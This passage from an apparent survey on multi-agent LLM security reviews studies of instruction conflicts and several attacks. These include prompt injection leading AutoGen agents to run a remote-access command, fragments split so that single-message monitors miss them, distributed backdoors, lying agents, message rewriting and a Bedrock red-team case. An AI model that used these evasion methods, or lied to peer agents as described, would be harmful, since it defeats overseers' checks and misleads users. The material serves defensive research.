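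Position is also too coarse to rank instructions from agents that share the same position. Zhang and colleagues' Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy is meant to solve this problem. The harness wraps every instruction in a numbered tag, and a general rule at the top gives priority to the lower number.

In the April 2026 study, a typical coding task asked for a short program and gave twelve style instructions, some of which conflicted, such as demands for two-space and four-space indentation. The model had to write a working program that satisfied the winning instruction in each group of conflicting ones. The other half of the benchmark inserted conflicts into the instructions of 46 existing agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with those of GPT-5, which scored above 99% on tests with two ranks.

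That contrast exaggerates the effect of extra ranks, because the tests with two ranks also required much less. A better comparison uses three versions of the coding tasks with the same number of winning instructions. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model, between the version with six ranks and no conflicts and the one with twelve ranks and up to eleven conflicts. But the numbers of ranks, conflicts and total instructions increased together, so the drop can't be attributed to ranks alone.

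Two other results matter more for an attacker:

- GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about eight points on the coding tasks when the tags changed from "lower number wins" to "higher number wins", although the ordering carried the same information.
- Changing the numbers slightly without changing their order flipped the result on 16.4% of GPT-5.4's tasks. Some of those might have flipped on a plain rerun too.

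Neither change would affect a model that compared only the ranks. When ranks are tied, the study's rule is that the later instruction wins. In a court where both parties have the same rank, this would favour whoever writes last.

The benchmark assigned its ranks at random, so it tests only whether a model can apply a ranking it is given. A developer still has to work out the right ranking, such as whether the clerk outranks the prosecutor, and on which subjects.

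### Why models follow the wrong instruction

A wrong final answer doesn't reveal whether an agent abandoned its role or just did the job badly. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, designed a role adherence score to separate the two. A language model first writes a marking guide for the particular task and role. A second model then grades the agent from 1 to 5 on four questions:

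- Goal alignment: do the agent's steps advance the assigned task, and does it refuse requests outside it?
- Role consistency: does it keep to the methods and manner of its role under pressure?
- Knowledge boundary: does it stay within what the role should know, and admit uncertainty?
- Constraint compliance: does it obey explicit prohibitions?

The score is the plain average of the four grades:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(s_{\text{goal}} + s_{\text{role}} + s_{\text{knowledge}} + s_{\text{constraint}}\right)$$

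A clerk that issued an order would lose marks for role consistency, and a judge that relied on facts outside the record would lose marks for knowledge boundary. But weighting the criteria equally can hide a serious breach. An agent that leaks a sealed record but is otherwise faultless could score 1 on one criterion and 5 on the other three, for an average of 4.

Wan and colleagues then looked for where in the network models resolve conflicts between instructions. A language model processes text in layers, each containing attention heads that determine how much each word draws on the words before it. The researchers gave two small open models matched prompts in which the user either agreed with the system prompt or contradicted it. They measured how much each head's attention changed in size, direction and distribution.

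The attention heads that changed most clustered in layers 19 to 23 of Qwen2.5-7B and 18 to 22 of Llama 3.1-8B. Wan and colleagues call these middle layers, but they lie past the midpoint of both models, which have 28 and 32 layers respectively. The change in attention is weak evidence that these heads resolve the conflict, because a contradictory prompt also contains different words, which could change attention too.

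In a stronger test, Wan and colleagues retrained only the layers they had identified, using pairs of answers in which one had a higher role adherence score. With AutoGen agents running on Llama, accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 29.2% to 34.8%. Retraining randomly chosen layers raised it to 31.3%, so choosing the right layers seems to account for more than half of the gain.

The 5.6-point rise is a gain in correct answers, though the paper's abstract presents it as better compliance with the instruction hierarchy. It is the largest rise in 32 comparisons across agent frameworks, question sets and models. The median rise was about 0.8 points, and accuracy fell slightly in two comparisons. The role adherence score rose in 31 of the 32, which is less surprising because the same score was used to select the training examples.

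Kariyappa and Suh's results suggest that no single repair inside the network would be enough. They divide failures by the first step that goes wrong:

1. The model overlooks or misstates a relevant instruction.
2. It finds the instructions but picks the wrong winner.
3. It picks the right winner in its reasoning and then gives an answer that disobeys it.

To tell these apart, a language model compared the answers from Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the reasoning each model wrote beforehand. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, but some mismatches were stark. In one case, the system prompt contained a secret code that the model must never reveal, and the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model's written reasoning included the rule against revealing the code, but its answer contained the code anyway.

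The most common cause of failure depended on the model, the task and the length of the conversation. When the request came straight after the rule, Qwen3.6 failed mostly because it gave priority to the wrong instruction. With more harmless conversation in between, it increasingly lost track of the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety tasks came mainly from deciding correctly which instruction to follow and then not following it. Retraining the layers that resolve conflicts between instructions might do little for a model that has lost track of one of them.

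An attacker may be able to exploit the distance between a rule and a later request that conflicts with it. In a separate test, a system prompt told Gemma 4 to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one harmless exchange, and never after eight. A party to the simulated court could try something similar by sending the judge many harmless messages before making a request that the judge's profile forbids.

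When Kariyappa and Suh asked Gemma 4 directly whether the latest message contradicted a higher instruction, it answered correctly almost every time, even after eight exchanges. It could still recognise the conflict when asked about it, but didn't do so while working on another task.

These studies offer only indirect evidence about conflicts between peer agents. Wan and colleagues tested user instructions that conflicted with a system prompt, as Kariyappa and Suh did in these tests, and Zhang and colleagues put all the conflicting instructions in one message.

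### A refusal that binds only one agent

An agent can resolve a conflict correctly and still fail to protect the system if another agent has a different rule for the same act. Triedman and colleagues used false error reports to lead orchestrators to run hostile programs. They also published the log of a run in which the agents' own attempts to be careful created the danger.

A user asked a team of AutoGen agents what a file contained. The file included a crude planted instruction to give an outsider remote control of the computer. This type of injection almost never worked on these systems. The coding agent recognised the instruction, warned the user not to follow it, and recommended a malware scan. The code-running agent then reported that it had found no code to run and asked for some. The file-reading agent responded with an example of the dangerous command and a warning not to execute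 it. The code-running agent executed the command, which opened the remote connection. Triedman and colleagues report this last step in their main text, but the printed log stops just before it.

The three agents had different rules for the same command. The coding agent would not write it, the file-reading agent would write it as an illustration, and the code-running agent would run whatever code it found. Each rule is defensible. Security teachers show students dangerous commands, and running code is the code-running agent's purpose.

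The warning failed partly because the file-reading agent wrote it as a comment inside the example, and a command shell skips comments. The code-running agent's request for code also appears word for word in the log of another run, which suggests that ordinary software produced it from a template. The command may therefore have run without any language model processing it after the file-reading agent wrote it.

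The coding agent's refusal did not limit what the other agents could do. It was one more message in a shared conversation, and another request for code followed, as if the missing program were an unfinished step. A run in CrewAI went wrong in a similar way. The agents noted that running a file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. They practised on a dummy file, found that its contents weren't what the user had asked for, and then ran the original.

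Where any one agent's consent is enough, adding agents can make a system less safe. Suppose each of $n$ agents independently agrees to a harmful step with probability $p$. The chance that at least one agrees is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a request needs approval from only one of five agents, and each independently refuses it 95% of the time, it would get through about 23% of the time. The true figure would usually be lower, because agents that run on the same model tend to refuse the same things. An attacker can raise it again by sending the request to the agent with the loosest rule.

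Both runs are anecdotes from systems built on 2024 models. Triedman and colleagues mention many cases where individual agents refused but the system completed the attack anyway, though they don't give a rate. A current model might decline to write the example, but the code-running agent's rule would be unchanged, and dangerous code could still come from somewhere else.

Contradictory readings can also occur without language models. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that the software that approves a command can interpret it differently from the software that executes it, even when each follows its own specification.

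### The document that nobody served

In the AutoGen run, at least one agent noticed the danger, but sensible rules can also combine so that no agent sees any sign of it. Suppose the simulated court is trying a company for stealing a shipment, and the charge lists numbered statements, each with a supporting document. The prosecutor has searched the web and found a delivery record that an outsider forged and placed on what looks like a courier's site.

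The prosecutor files the record with the clerk and cites it in the charge. The defendant receives the charge but never the record, because no rule gives any agent the job of sending it. The court then proceeds as follows:

| Agent | Rule | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | Support every statement with a document | Writes statement 14, that the defendant signed for the shipment on 3 March, and cites the record |
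| Defendant | Do not comment on documents you have not seen | Answers the other statements and leaves out number 14 |
| Clerk | Record unopposed statements as agreed | Lists statement 14 as agreed |
| Judge | Treat agreed facts as proved | Finds that the defendant had the shipment, and convicts |

The defendant's own records show that its office was closed on 3 March. It leaves statement 14 unanswered because using those records would mean disputing a document it has not seen. A general denial of the charge wouldn't help either if the clerk looks for an answer to each numbered statement.

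Each rule has a good reason. The defendant's rule prevents it from inventing details about documents it hasn't read, which language models readily do. The clerk's rule spares the judge from deciding undisputed points, and the judge's rule gives the clerk's list a purpose.

The clerk and the judge misinterpreted the defendant's silence. The defendant's rules forced it to stay silent, but the clerk recorded the silence as consent, and the judge treated that consent as proof. When the judge gave its verdict, its context listed the fact as agreed and didn't show that the defendant had never seen the evidence.

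No agent broke a rule, so testing each agent separately would reveal no fault. In Kariyappa and Suh's terms, each agent identified its active instructions, had no conflict to resolve, and did as instructed. All four agents could get full marks on Wan and colleagues' role adherence score. A filter for planted commands would also miss the forged record, because it contained a false claim but no instructions.

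The outsider's attack depended on the prosecutor happening to find the page. A prosecutor that cheats within its role could exploit the same gap deliberately by citing its weakest evidence in documents it knows the defendant will never receive. The permitted moves in Badhe's simulated litigation combined in a similar way. However, the unserved document is a constructed example, so it doesn't indicate how often real systems fail this way.

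Changing any one of the last three rules would stop the attack, but each change has a drawback. If the defendant could comment on documents it had not seen, it might make things up. If the judge required separate proof of every agreed fact, the clerk's list would save no work. If the clerk counted every silence as a denial, a defendant could contest the whole charge without answering any of it.

Rule 8(b) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure addresses this problem in human courts. An allegation that a party fails to deny generally counts as admitted, but a party can state that it lacks the knowledge to answer, which counts as a denial. The simulated court could copy this by letting the defendant reply "not served" and giving the clerk a third category besides agreed and disputed.

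### Better-trained models or more consistent rules

Some of these failures should become rarer as models improve. When a peer asks for something that an agent's profile forbids, there is usually a right answer, and training can make models better at finding it. More reasoning already helps. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of Zhang and colleagues' coding tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% with high reasoning, though the gains were levelling off by then. Gemma 4 recognised nearly all of the conflicts that it failed to act on, which also suggests that models have unused ability.

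A more ambitious hope is that models will cope where the rules fall short. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A clerk with good judgment might ask whether the defendant had ever received the delivery record, and so stop the false fact from spreading.

A clerk that sets its rule aside when fairness seems to demand it can correct for an honest party's mistake, but a dishonest party can also talk it into setting the rule aside. For example, the prosecutor could argue that the defendant is only pretending not to have the record. The clerk would also have to know what the defendant had received, and better training can't give it information that its context lacks.

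The AutoGen run poses a different problem for the view that better training would prevent these attacks, because the coding agent already behaved as a well-trained model should. Better training might have stopped the file-reading agent from writing the example, but it could not have changed the code-running agent if that agent was ordinary software.

Making the rules consistent addresses these cases more directly, but developers need to compare more than two profiles at a time, because the false verdict required the rules of the defendant, the clerk and the judge together. A system of $n$ agents has $2^n - n - 1$ groups of two or more whose rules might combine badly. The court's four agents form 11 such groups, and twenty agents would form over a million.

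A more practical approach is to state what the whole system must never do and have the harness enforce it. The court's developer could require that no statement counts as agreed unless the other side has received the supporting document and answered. An AutoGen developer could require a person's approval for any command that an agent has flagged as dangerous. Neither requirement depends on how well a model ranks instructions. The second would let a compromised agent delay work by flagging harmless commands, but that is often less harmful than running a hostile one.

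The case for consistent rules rests on single runs and constructed examples, which are weaker evidence than the benchmarks that support training. Even so, training seems to be the right remedy only where one agent can see the whole conflict and someone has decided which rule should take priority. The case of the unserved document meets neither condition. No agent in the court can see another agent's context, so the harness would have to record which agent received which document to prevent that verdict.

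## How an attack can hide in the parts that no single agent sees

Developers have good reasons to divide information between agents. A judge can't reveal a sealed record it never reads, or hold earlier convictions against a defendant if it never learns of them. But this division can also leave every agent without the information it needs to recognise an attack. This is why the document that nobody served went unnoticed. The rules created that gap by accident, but an attacker can create one deliberately.

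### Two messages that are harmful only together

Suppose a third party supplies the clerk's profile and includes a rule that replies to routine schedules need no summary. The prosecutor files its main evidence under the title of a routine schedule. The defendant files a reply that refutes it, but the clerk leaves the reply out of the summary, so the judge never learns that the evidence was disputed. Someone who reviewed only the profile or only the prosecutor's filing would see nothing wrong, because the rule looks like a sensible way to save space and the title looks ordinary.

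Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, define this kind of attack for any number of fragments. For two messages $x_1$ and $x_2$, let $h$ equal 1 for something harmful and 0 otherwise, and let $C(x_1, x_2)$ be what results when the messages are combined. The attack satisfies

$$h(x_1) = 0, \qquad h(x_2) = 0, \qquad h(C(x_1, x_2)) = 1.$$

A check that reads one message at a time can't evaluate the third part of this condition, which depends on both messages. It could still block one of them, but it would have to block that message every time, including the many times when the other is absent. Blocking every filing with a routine title would stop a lot of legitimate ones.

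A harmless message can still look strange, which might give the attack away. Hu and Wang therefore add a second condition, about how closely the attacker's messages resemble ordinary ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the two, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of messages. For any detector that reads a single message,

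$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le \varepsilon.$$

The share of attack messages that a detector flags can't differ from the share of ordinary messages it flags by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the detector flags 5% of ordinary messages, it can flag at most 10% of attack messages. A more capable detector has the same limit unless it reads something other than these messages.

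### A key in the request and a template in the agent

In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested a two-part attack on a simulated system. A client agent splits a user's request into segments, and a router sends each segment to a specialised agent, such as one for flights or one for customer accounts. The attacker writes a request with a key in one segment and has altered the hidden prompt template of one specialised agent, but can't change the client agent, the router or any model's weights. The attack should activate only if the segment containing the key reaches the altered agent.

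Arif and colleagues used three topologies. In a star, the client sends every segment directly to an agent. In a chain, agents process the segments in sequence. In a directed acyclic graph, paths can branch and merge but never loop. An optimisation procedure chose which segment carried the key, where the template was placed relative to the user's text, and how strongly the key influenced the router.

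When both the key and the template were present, optimisation raised the attack's average success rate across topologies from 23–33% to 60–65% on three small open models, Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. On each model, the rate reached 100% in the most vulnerable topology. On GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 73% of the time, while the key alone or the template alone triggered it in at most 5% of runs.

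These rates probably overstate the danger to a deployed system. The experiments counted an attack as successful if the altered agent's output contained a marker word, so they measured activation but not harm. The router's response to the key was also a setting in the simulation. At the highest setting, the key added up to 80 percentage points to the chance that an account-related segment reached the altered agent. A real attacker would have to find wording with that effect on a real router. When the key did not affect routing, the attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded 22% of the time.

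The two halves of the attack were not always harmless on their own. In one configuration of Mistral-7B, the template produced the marker in half of the runs without any key, although Arif and colleagues describe false activations as near zero. Testing that agent by itself would therefore have exposed the attack.

Five guard models, which are classifiers that read one prompt or response at a time and flag unsafe ones, detected some of the attacks before optimisation, so the halves of those attacks must have looked somewhat suspicious. After optimisation, detection fell sharply for all five guards and almost to zero for the smaller ones. Restricting which tools the agents could call reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5-mini from 73% to 62%, and giving each agent only the text it needed reduced it to 58%.

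### A program divided among several agents

Attackers can also split a program. A backdoor is a hidden function that stays dormant until a trigger activates it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Shadows*, distributed one over several agents, arranged in a star around a manager:

1. The attacker tampers with some of the agents' tools, so that each returns its normal result followed by an encrypted piece of a program.
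2. The attacker gives the system a task worded so that the agents will call those tools.
3. The agents treat the encrypted text as noise and finish the task, but the pieces remain in their memories.
4. Software outside the agents collects the pieces, decrypts them and runs the program, which copies private data.

The attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time on two sets of tasks, with five models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents completed their ordinary tasks about as well as before, so a user would not have noticed the attack. On a harder set of tasks, where the agents often failed to do what they were asked, the attack succeeded 51% to 77% of the time.

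This attacker is unusually powerful, able to read every agent's memory and run software afterwards, and so could run a hostile program without first hiding it among the agents. Splitting the program still conceals it until the end and lets one piece collect private data that an agent passes to a tool. But the agents only carry the pieces, and none of them has to believe or obey anything false.

In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack with smaller models and split it into four pieces, all of which had to arrive for it to work. It succeeded in 43.6% of the 981 runs in which a tool planted at least one piece. General-purpose safety checkers were almost useless. One language model labelled nearly every run safe, while a guard model trained on unsafe agent behaviour flagged 92% of all runs, most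 of which were harmless.

A detector trained on this particular attack did much better because encrypted text is conspicuous. It flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, typically twelve steps before the run ended, and gave false alarms on about 1% of the runs without planted pieces. A version that read only one tool result at a time caught between 94% and 100%, so checking single messages could reveal the pieces even though they were hidden from the agents' users.

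The researchers then re-encoded the pieces as ordinary English words and stopped the detectors from using the length of the text. The detector that read the whole run so far caught 44% of attacks, and the one that read single results caught 30%, whereas reading the whole run had not helped when the pieces stood out.

Hu and Wang tested how much a checker must see to detect this kind of attack. They hid a data-stealing program in fragments that read like ordinary reports and ran the attack 50 times on a system using Qwen2.5-14B. Each checker's threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of ordinary runs.

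| What the checker read | Attacks blocked, of 50 |
|---|---|
| One fragment at a time | 0 |
| All fragments, still encoded | 0 |
| All fragments, after trying standard decoding methods | 0 |
| All fragments, with a language model guessing at the hidden content | 6 |
| All fragments, with an existing prompt-injection detector | 10 |
| The decoded program | 50 |

Only the last checker was reliable, and Hu and Wang had told it which family of codes the attacker used. They present it as an upper limit, not a deployable defence. Collecting every message in one place therefore isn't enough, because a checker also has to recover the form in which the harm is visible.

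That form is easiest to specify for computer code, because code either runs or doesn't. The clerk's profile and the prosecutor's title combine into a misleading summary, and there is no comparable test for that. One of Hu and Wang's monitors, trained to detect the structure of code, ranked harmful plain-language instructions as less suspicious than ordinary text.

### Lies about an agent that isn't there

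A lying agent can put the whole lie in one message if the only agent that could contradict it will never read that message. Suppose the court lets the prosecutor send private messages to the judge about procedure and to the defendant about a settlement. One disputed statement is that the defendant's driver collected the missing shipment.

1. The prosecutor tells the judge that the defendant has conceded the statement.
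2. The prosecutor tells the defendant that the judge has already ruled the statement proved and wants no further argument about it.
3. The defendant accepts orders in the judge's name, so it drops the point.
4. The judge sees that the defendant no longer argues the point, which fits the reported concession.

Each lie creates evidence for the other. The judge could expose both by asking the defendant over a direct channel whether it concedes the statement, without the prosecutor relaying the question or the answer. The judge would learn that the defendant had not conceded, and the defendant would learn that the judge was still deciding.

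A shared record of every concession and ruling, which all the agents could read, would do the same without a conversation. The harness would have to copy each entry from the output of the agent that conceded or ruled, because if the prosecutor could write to the record, it would enter the same lies there. The court would also need a rule that an unlisted concession or ruling has no effect. Otherwise the prosecutor could claim that the record was out of date.

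Experiments confirm that false claims influence other agents, although none reproduces this pair of lies. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that telling one agent to deceive another raised a reviewing agent's approval rate for flawed requests by 31 to 36 percentage points. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, studied groups in which no member could check a claim alone. Five agents each saw some of an object's moves between containers, and their combined observations showed where it ended up. In half of the runs, one of the two agents that had seen the last move lied.

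When all the agents were honest, at least three of the other four agents gave the right location in 72.5% of runs. With one lying agent, the figure fell to 14.2%. The groups ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, and accuracy dropped sharply for all three.

One version of the lie resembles the prosecutor's. The liar had received a private message from another agent before the last move but claimed it arrived afterwards, which made old information look current. Groups recovered from this lie more often than from an invented move, perhaps partly because the message's real sender took part in the discussion.

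Three rounds of public discussion did not generally expose the liar, and mostly turned uncertainty into agreement on the wrong location. The second witness to the last move told the truth throughout, and the other agents mentioned its testimony about as often as the liar's. But by the final round, 71% of their statements endorsed the liar's version and 25% endorsed the honest witness's. The lie still misled groups after the liar left. In a test with GPT-5.5, groups found the right location in 77.5% of runs when the key witness left without testifying, and in 31% when it left after lying.

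These agents could compare testimony but had no record to check it against. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) suggests that a record makes a large difference. Users asked agents to act on an item and sometimes claimed that nothing else depended on it, which the agents could check with a search. When the claim was false, 27 earlier agents went ahead in less than a third of runs, compared with about two thirds when the user made no claim, so the claim seems to have prompted them to check. The newest models usually opened the underlying records and never acted on a false claim. An agent that could look up a reported concession might do equally well, as long as a missing entry clearly meant there was no concession.

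### Secrets inferred from permitted answers

An outsider can also combine pieces of information that different agents give away. Suppose the court answers questions from the public, and one of the defendant's employees is a protected witness. The prosecutor might say that the witness works for the defendant. The clerk might say on which two days the witness testified. The defendant might say which employees were absent on a given day. If only one employee was absent on both days, the outsider can work out the witness's name, although no agent disclosed it.

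This attack has the same structure as the two-message attack, except that the pieces come together outside the system. No agent ever has the combined pieces, so even a perfect check of what each agent receives would miss the attack.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured this kind of leak in 119 scenarios. Each defending agent held one table, such as customers' names, purchases or insurance claims. An attacker running on Qwen3-32B questioned the agents in turn and tried to combine their answers to infer something private, such as that a named customer was worried about an undiagnosed heart problem. The scenarios also included harmless conclusions that required combining answers in the same way.

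In the table below, the first number in each cell is the share of private conclusions that the attacker failed to reach, and the second is the share of harmless conclusions that the questioner reached. Higher is better for both.

| Defending model | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Each agent infers the questioner's aim | Agents pool their query histories and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
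| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With ordinary reasoning, Qwen and Gemini seem to have offered no protection. When Qwen was defending, the attacker failed to reach 31.1% of the private conclusions, and the questioner failed to reach the same share of the harmless ones. For Gemini, both failure rates were 34.1%. The attacker's failures against both models were therefore probably ordinary mistakes. GPT-5 did protect some secrets, because attempts to reach private conclusions failed about twice as often as attempts to reach harmless ones.

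Agents that tried to infer the questioner's aim protected far more secrets, but they also refused more harmless requests. In the last column, the agents shared what each had been asked and had answered, but not their tables, and any agent could veto an answer. This protected nearly as many secrets and allowed at least as much harmless use as ordinary reasoning did. A simpler instruction that only listed the sensitive combinations allowed up to 76.4% of harmless conclusions on Qwen, but protected few secrets on that model.

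Pooling the agents' histories seems to have helped mainly by showing them which requests were safe to answer, and it may not explain why secrets were protected. In another of Patil and colleagues' tests, a single agent that knew only its own history voted several times on each request and refused if any vote was against answering. It protected more secrets than the pooled defence on Qwen and Gemini (97.1% and 92.7%), though fewer on GPT-5. However, it allowed only 57.4% and 61.0% of the harmless conclusions on those first two models.

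Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask, so the leaks are probably close to the most that such an attacker could obtain. An outsider who had to find out where each piece was would probably do worse. But one who asked each question under a different name might get past the pooled histories, because no history would show the questions as a series.

An attacker can learn some secrets without questioning the agents. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers an observer who sees only the final output of a sequence of agents and uses statistical traces in that output to infer secrets held by earlier agents. The leak comes from how the agents pass information along, so limits on each agent separately don't determine how much the whole sequence reveals.

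### What it costs to let agents see more

If every agent in the court could read everything, the judge could look for the supposed concession, and the clerk could see that its profile was suppressing the defendant's replies. But each agent would also read far more text written by people who want to mislead it. If the parties submit 40 filings and only the clerk reads them, as happens now, planted text has 40 chances to influence an agent. If all four agents read every filing, it has 160, including 40 chances to influence the judge, whose orders take effect.

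Secrets also become harder to protect when every agent holds them. If all four agents hold a sealed record, an outsider can question whichever is easiest to fool, instead of having to get it from the one agent that holds it now. Arif and colleagues' results also favour dividing information to some extent, since giving each agent only the text it needed lowered the attack's success rate by 15 percentage points.

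Agents can expose these attacks without sharing everything they know, and how much they need to share depends on the attack. Exposing the prosecutor's two lies takes only a shared list of concessions and rulings, without the evidence behind them. To recognise a series of questions from one outsider, the agents have to share their query histories, which are more sensitive because they include answers, but they can still keep their tables private.

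An attack split across messages takes the most work to expose because nobody knows in advance which two messages matter. A checker would have to read every message in full, including sealed records and hostile filings. It would then hold more secrets than any agent in the court, and an attacker could plant text for it to read too.

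## Forged and altered messages, and attacks on deployed software

The prosecutor's two lies in the simulated court worked even though the judge and the defendant both knew who was writing to them. Attackers can also forge the sender of a message. The defendant obeys orders sent in the judge's name, so anyone who can impersonate the judge can tell it to drop its defence.

### How an agent knows who sent a message

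An agent can have three kinds of evidence about who sent a message: a name in the text, the message's position in the conversation, and a credential that software checks.

A name in a message's text is very weak evidence of who wrote it, because the writer can put any name there. For example, if a court clerk identifies filings by their headings, a defendant can file a damaging document under the prosecutor's name.

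A message's position in an agent's input is harder to imitate, because the harness sets it. An attacker can still get planted text into a trusted position, for example when a sentence from a web page reaches a subagent in the place where its user's request belongs.

A harness can also rely on poor evidence that something came from the user. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but it never checked that a person had clicked. Another browser extension could fake the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar.

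A credential is a secret, or something that only the holder of a secret can produce. One example is a digital signature. The sender's software uses a private key to compute a signature $s$ from the message $m$, and the receiver's software checks it with a matching public key:

$$\text{Verify}(\text{public key}, m, s) = \text{true}$$

A signature check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly that message, so changing one character makes it fail. An attacker without the key can't sign a new message but can resend an old one whose signature is still valid. The signed text therefore needs a date or case number that the receiver also checks.

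The harness has to verify signatures, because a language model can't do so by reading them. Any assurance in the message that its signature is valid is just another claim by whoever wrote the message.

Even a correct check proves only who sent the message, not why they sent it. If planted text leads the clerk to write a false summary, the clerk's harness will still sign it, and the judge's harness will correctly confirm that it came from the clerk unaltered.

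### Messages rewritten between honest agents

Without signatures or some similar protection, an attacker can leave every agent untouched and change only what one of them receives. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, call this an agent-in-the-middle attack. Their attacker knows the system's task but not its topology or models, and can intercept only the messages going to one victim agent. A language model does the rewriting:

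1. It reads the messages on their way to the victim.
2. It judges how far its previous instructions have moved the system towards the attacker's goal.
3. It writes new instructions that suit the victim's role and delivers them to the victim.
4. The victim responds, and the other agents treat its response as honest work.

He, Lin and colleagues tested two frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen and Camel, with every agent running on GPT-4o. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in biology and physics and two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. In one version of the attack, the attacker's goal was to make the system produce a particular wrong result. For the questions, this meant shifting the answer by four letters, such as from A to E. For the programs, it meant adding a function that scanned the names of the user's files. In the other version, the goal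 was to make the system refuse the task.

The researchers arranged the agents in four topologies. In a chain, three agents worked in sequence. In a tree, two pairs of agents each reported to a parent. In a fully connected group, three agents could all read each other's messages. In a random group, four agents had randomly chosen links. The table gives attack success rates for AutoGen, first for the particular wrong result and then for the refusal.

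| Task | Chain | Tree | Fully connected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 93.1% / 96.3% | 40.7% / 93.7% | 43.9% / 94.9% | 51.5% / 89.2% |
| Physics questions | 87.6% / 90.1% | 45.4% / 79.5% | 50.9% / 89.4% | 40.8% / 70.8% |
| HumanEval | 95.2% / 86.5% | 90.4% / 83.9% | 96.3% / 87.3% | 82.6% / 84.9% |
| MBPP | 96.9% / 85.9% | 90.5% / 74.1% | 92.4% / 87.8% | 76.8% / 65.8% |

Topology mattered most when the attacker wanted a wrong answer to a question. He, Lin and colleagues suggest that agents who can discuss an answer have a chance to challenge it, whereas each agent in a chain builds on the previous agent's work. Topology mattered less when the attacker wanted an extra function in a program, perhaps because the requested program still worked and the other agents had little reason to object.

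However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of topology from that of the victim's position. In the chain, the last agent saw only the victim's message before it submitted the answer. In the fully connected group, the victim spoke second of three, and a separate judging model then read the whole discussion. When the attacker targeted the third speaker instead, the attack's success rate on the biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly above the rate for the chain. In the tree, targeting a parent instead of one of the agents below it raised the rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. A fully connected group therefore offers little protection if the attacker can choose the last speaker.

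The Camel results don't show which topology is safer. For wrong answers in biology, the paper gives 48.7% for the tree and 68.2% for the fully connected group in one place, but swaps the two figures in another.

The attack also worked better when the rewritten messages were more persuasive. In AutoGen's fully connected group, the least persuasive version produced the wrong biology answer 13.6% of the time. Versions that claimed more expertise, gave more evidence and sounded more insistent raised this to 30.3% and then 43.9%. The victim evidently judged the messages to some extent, even though it had no way to tell that someone had altered them.

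He, Lin and colleagues then attacked two published systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, the attack put the unwanted function into at least 75% of programs, whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, targeting the chief technology officer or the programmer worked 45% to 69% of the time, but targeting the chief executive or the chief product officer never worked. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase of work, and those two agents take no part in writing code.

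The researchers gave the attacker access to the messages and did not break into a real network, so these results measure what happens once an attacker has that access. Encrypting the connection between two servers would stop someone who is only listening on the network from reading the messages, but not someone who controls a server that decrypts and forwards them. If all the agents run inside one program, an attacker who can rewrite their messages probably controls that program already.

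### Attacks on Bedrock and on Google's toolkit

Security companies have shown that an attacker often doesn't need access to the channel. Amazon Bedrock, a service businesses use to build AI applications, lets a supervisor agent delegate to collaborator agents. Some applications also have a router that sends simple requests straight to a collaborator. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a sample application that Amazon publishes for training. The application has a supervisor and three collaborators, which forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and reduce peak demand.

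The attacker in Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* is an ordinary user of the application's chatbot. The attack had four stages:

1. The researchers sent a message that a router and a supervisor would answer differently, to find out which one was handling requests.
2. They asked the supervisor what its collaborators could do. Its instructions forbade it to reveal their names, but its general descriptions were enough to identify each one's job.
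3. They told the supervisor to pass a message to one collaborator without changing it.
4. The solar-panel agent received the message and opened a support ticket that asked for a refund and free credits for the attacker. It was supposed to open tickets only for panel problems that it couldn't resolve.

Unit 42's researchers also got agents to describe their own instructions and tools. They ran every test in their own accounts with Bedrock's protections switched off, and they found no flaw in Bedrock itself. Amazon's security team recommended the service's built-in filter for prompt attacks, which stopped every attack when the researchers turned it on. That is good evidence for using the filter, but the researchers had designed these attacks for an application without it. An attacker who knew about the filter might write attacks that get past it.

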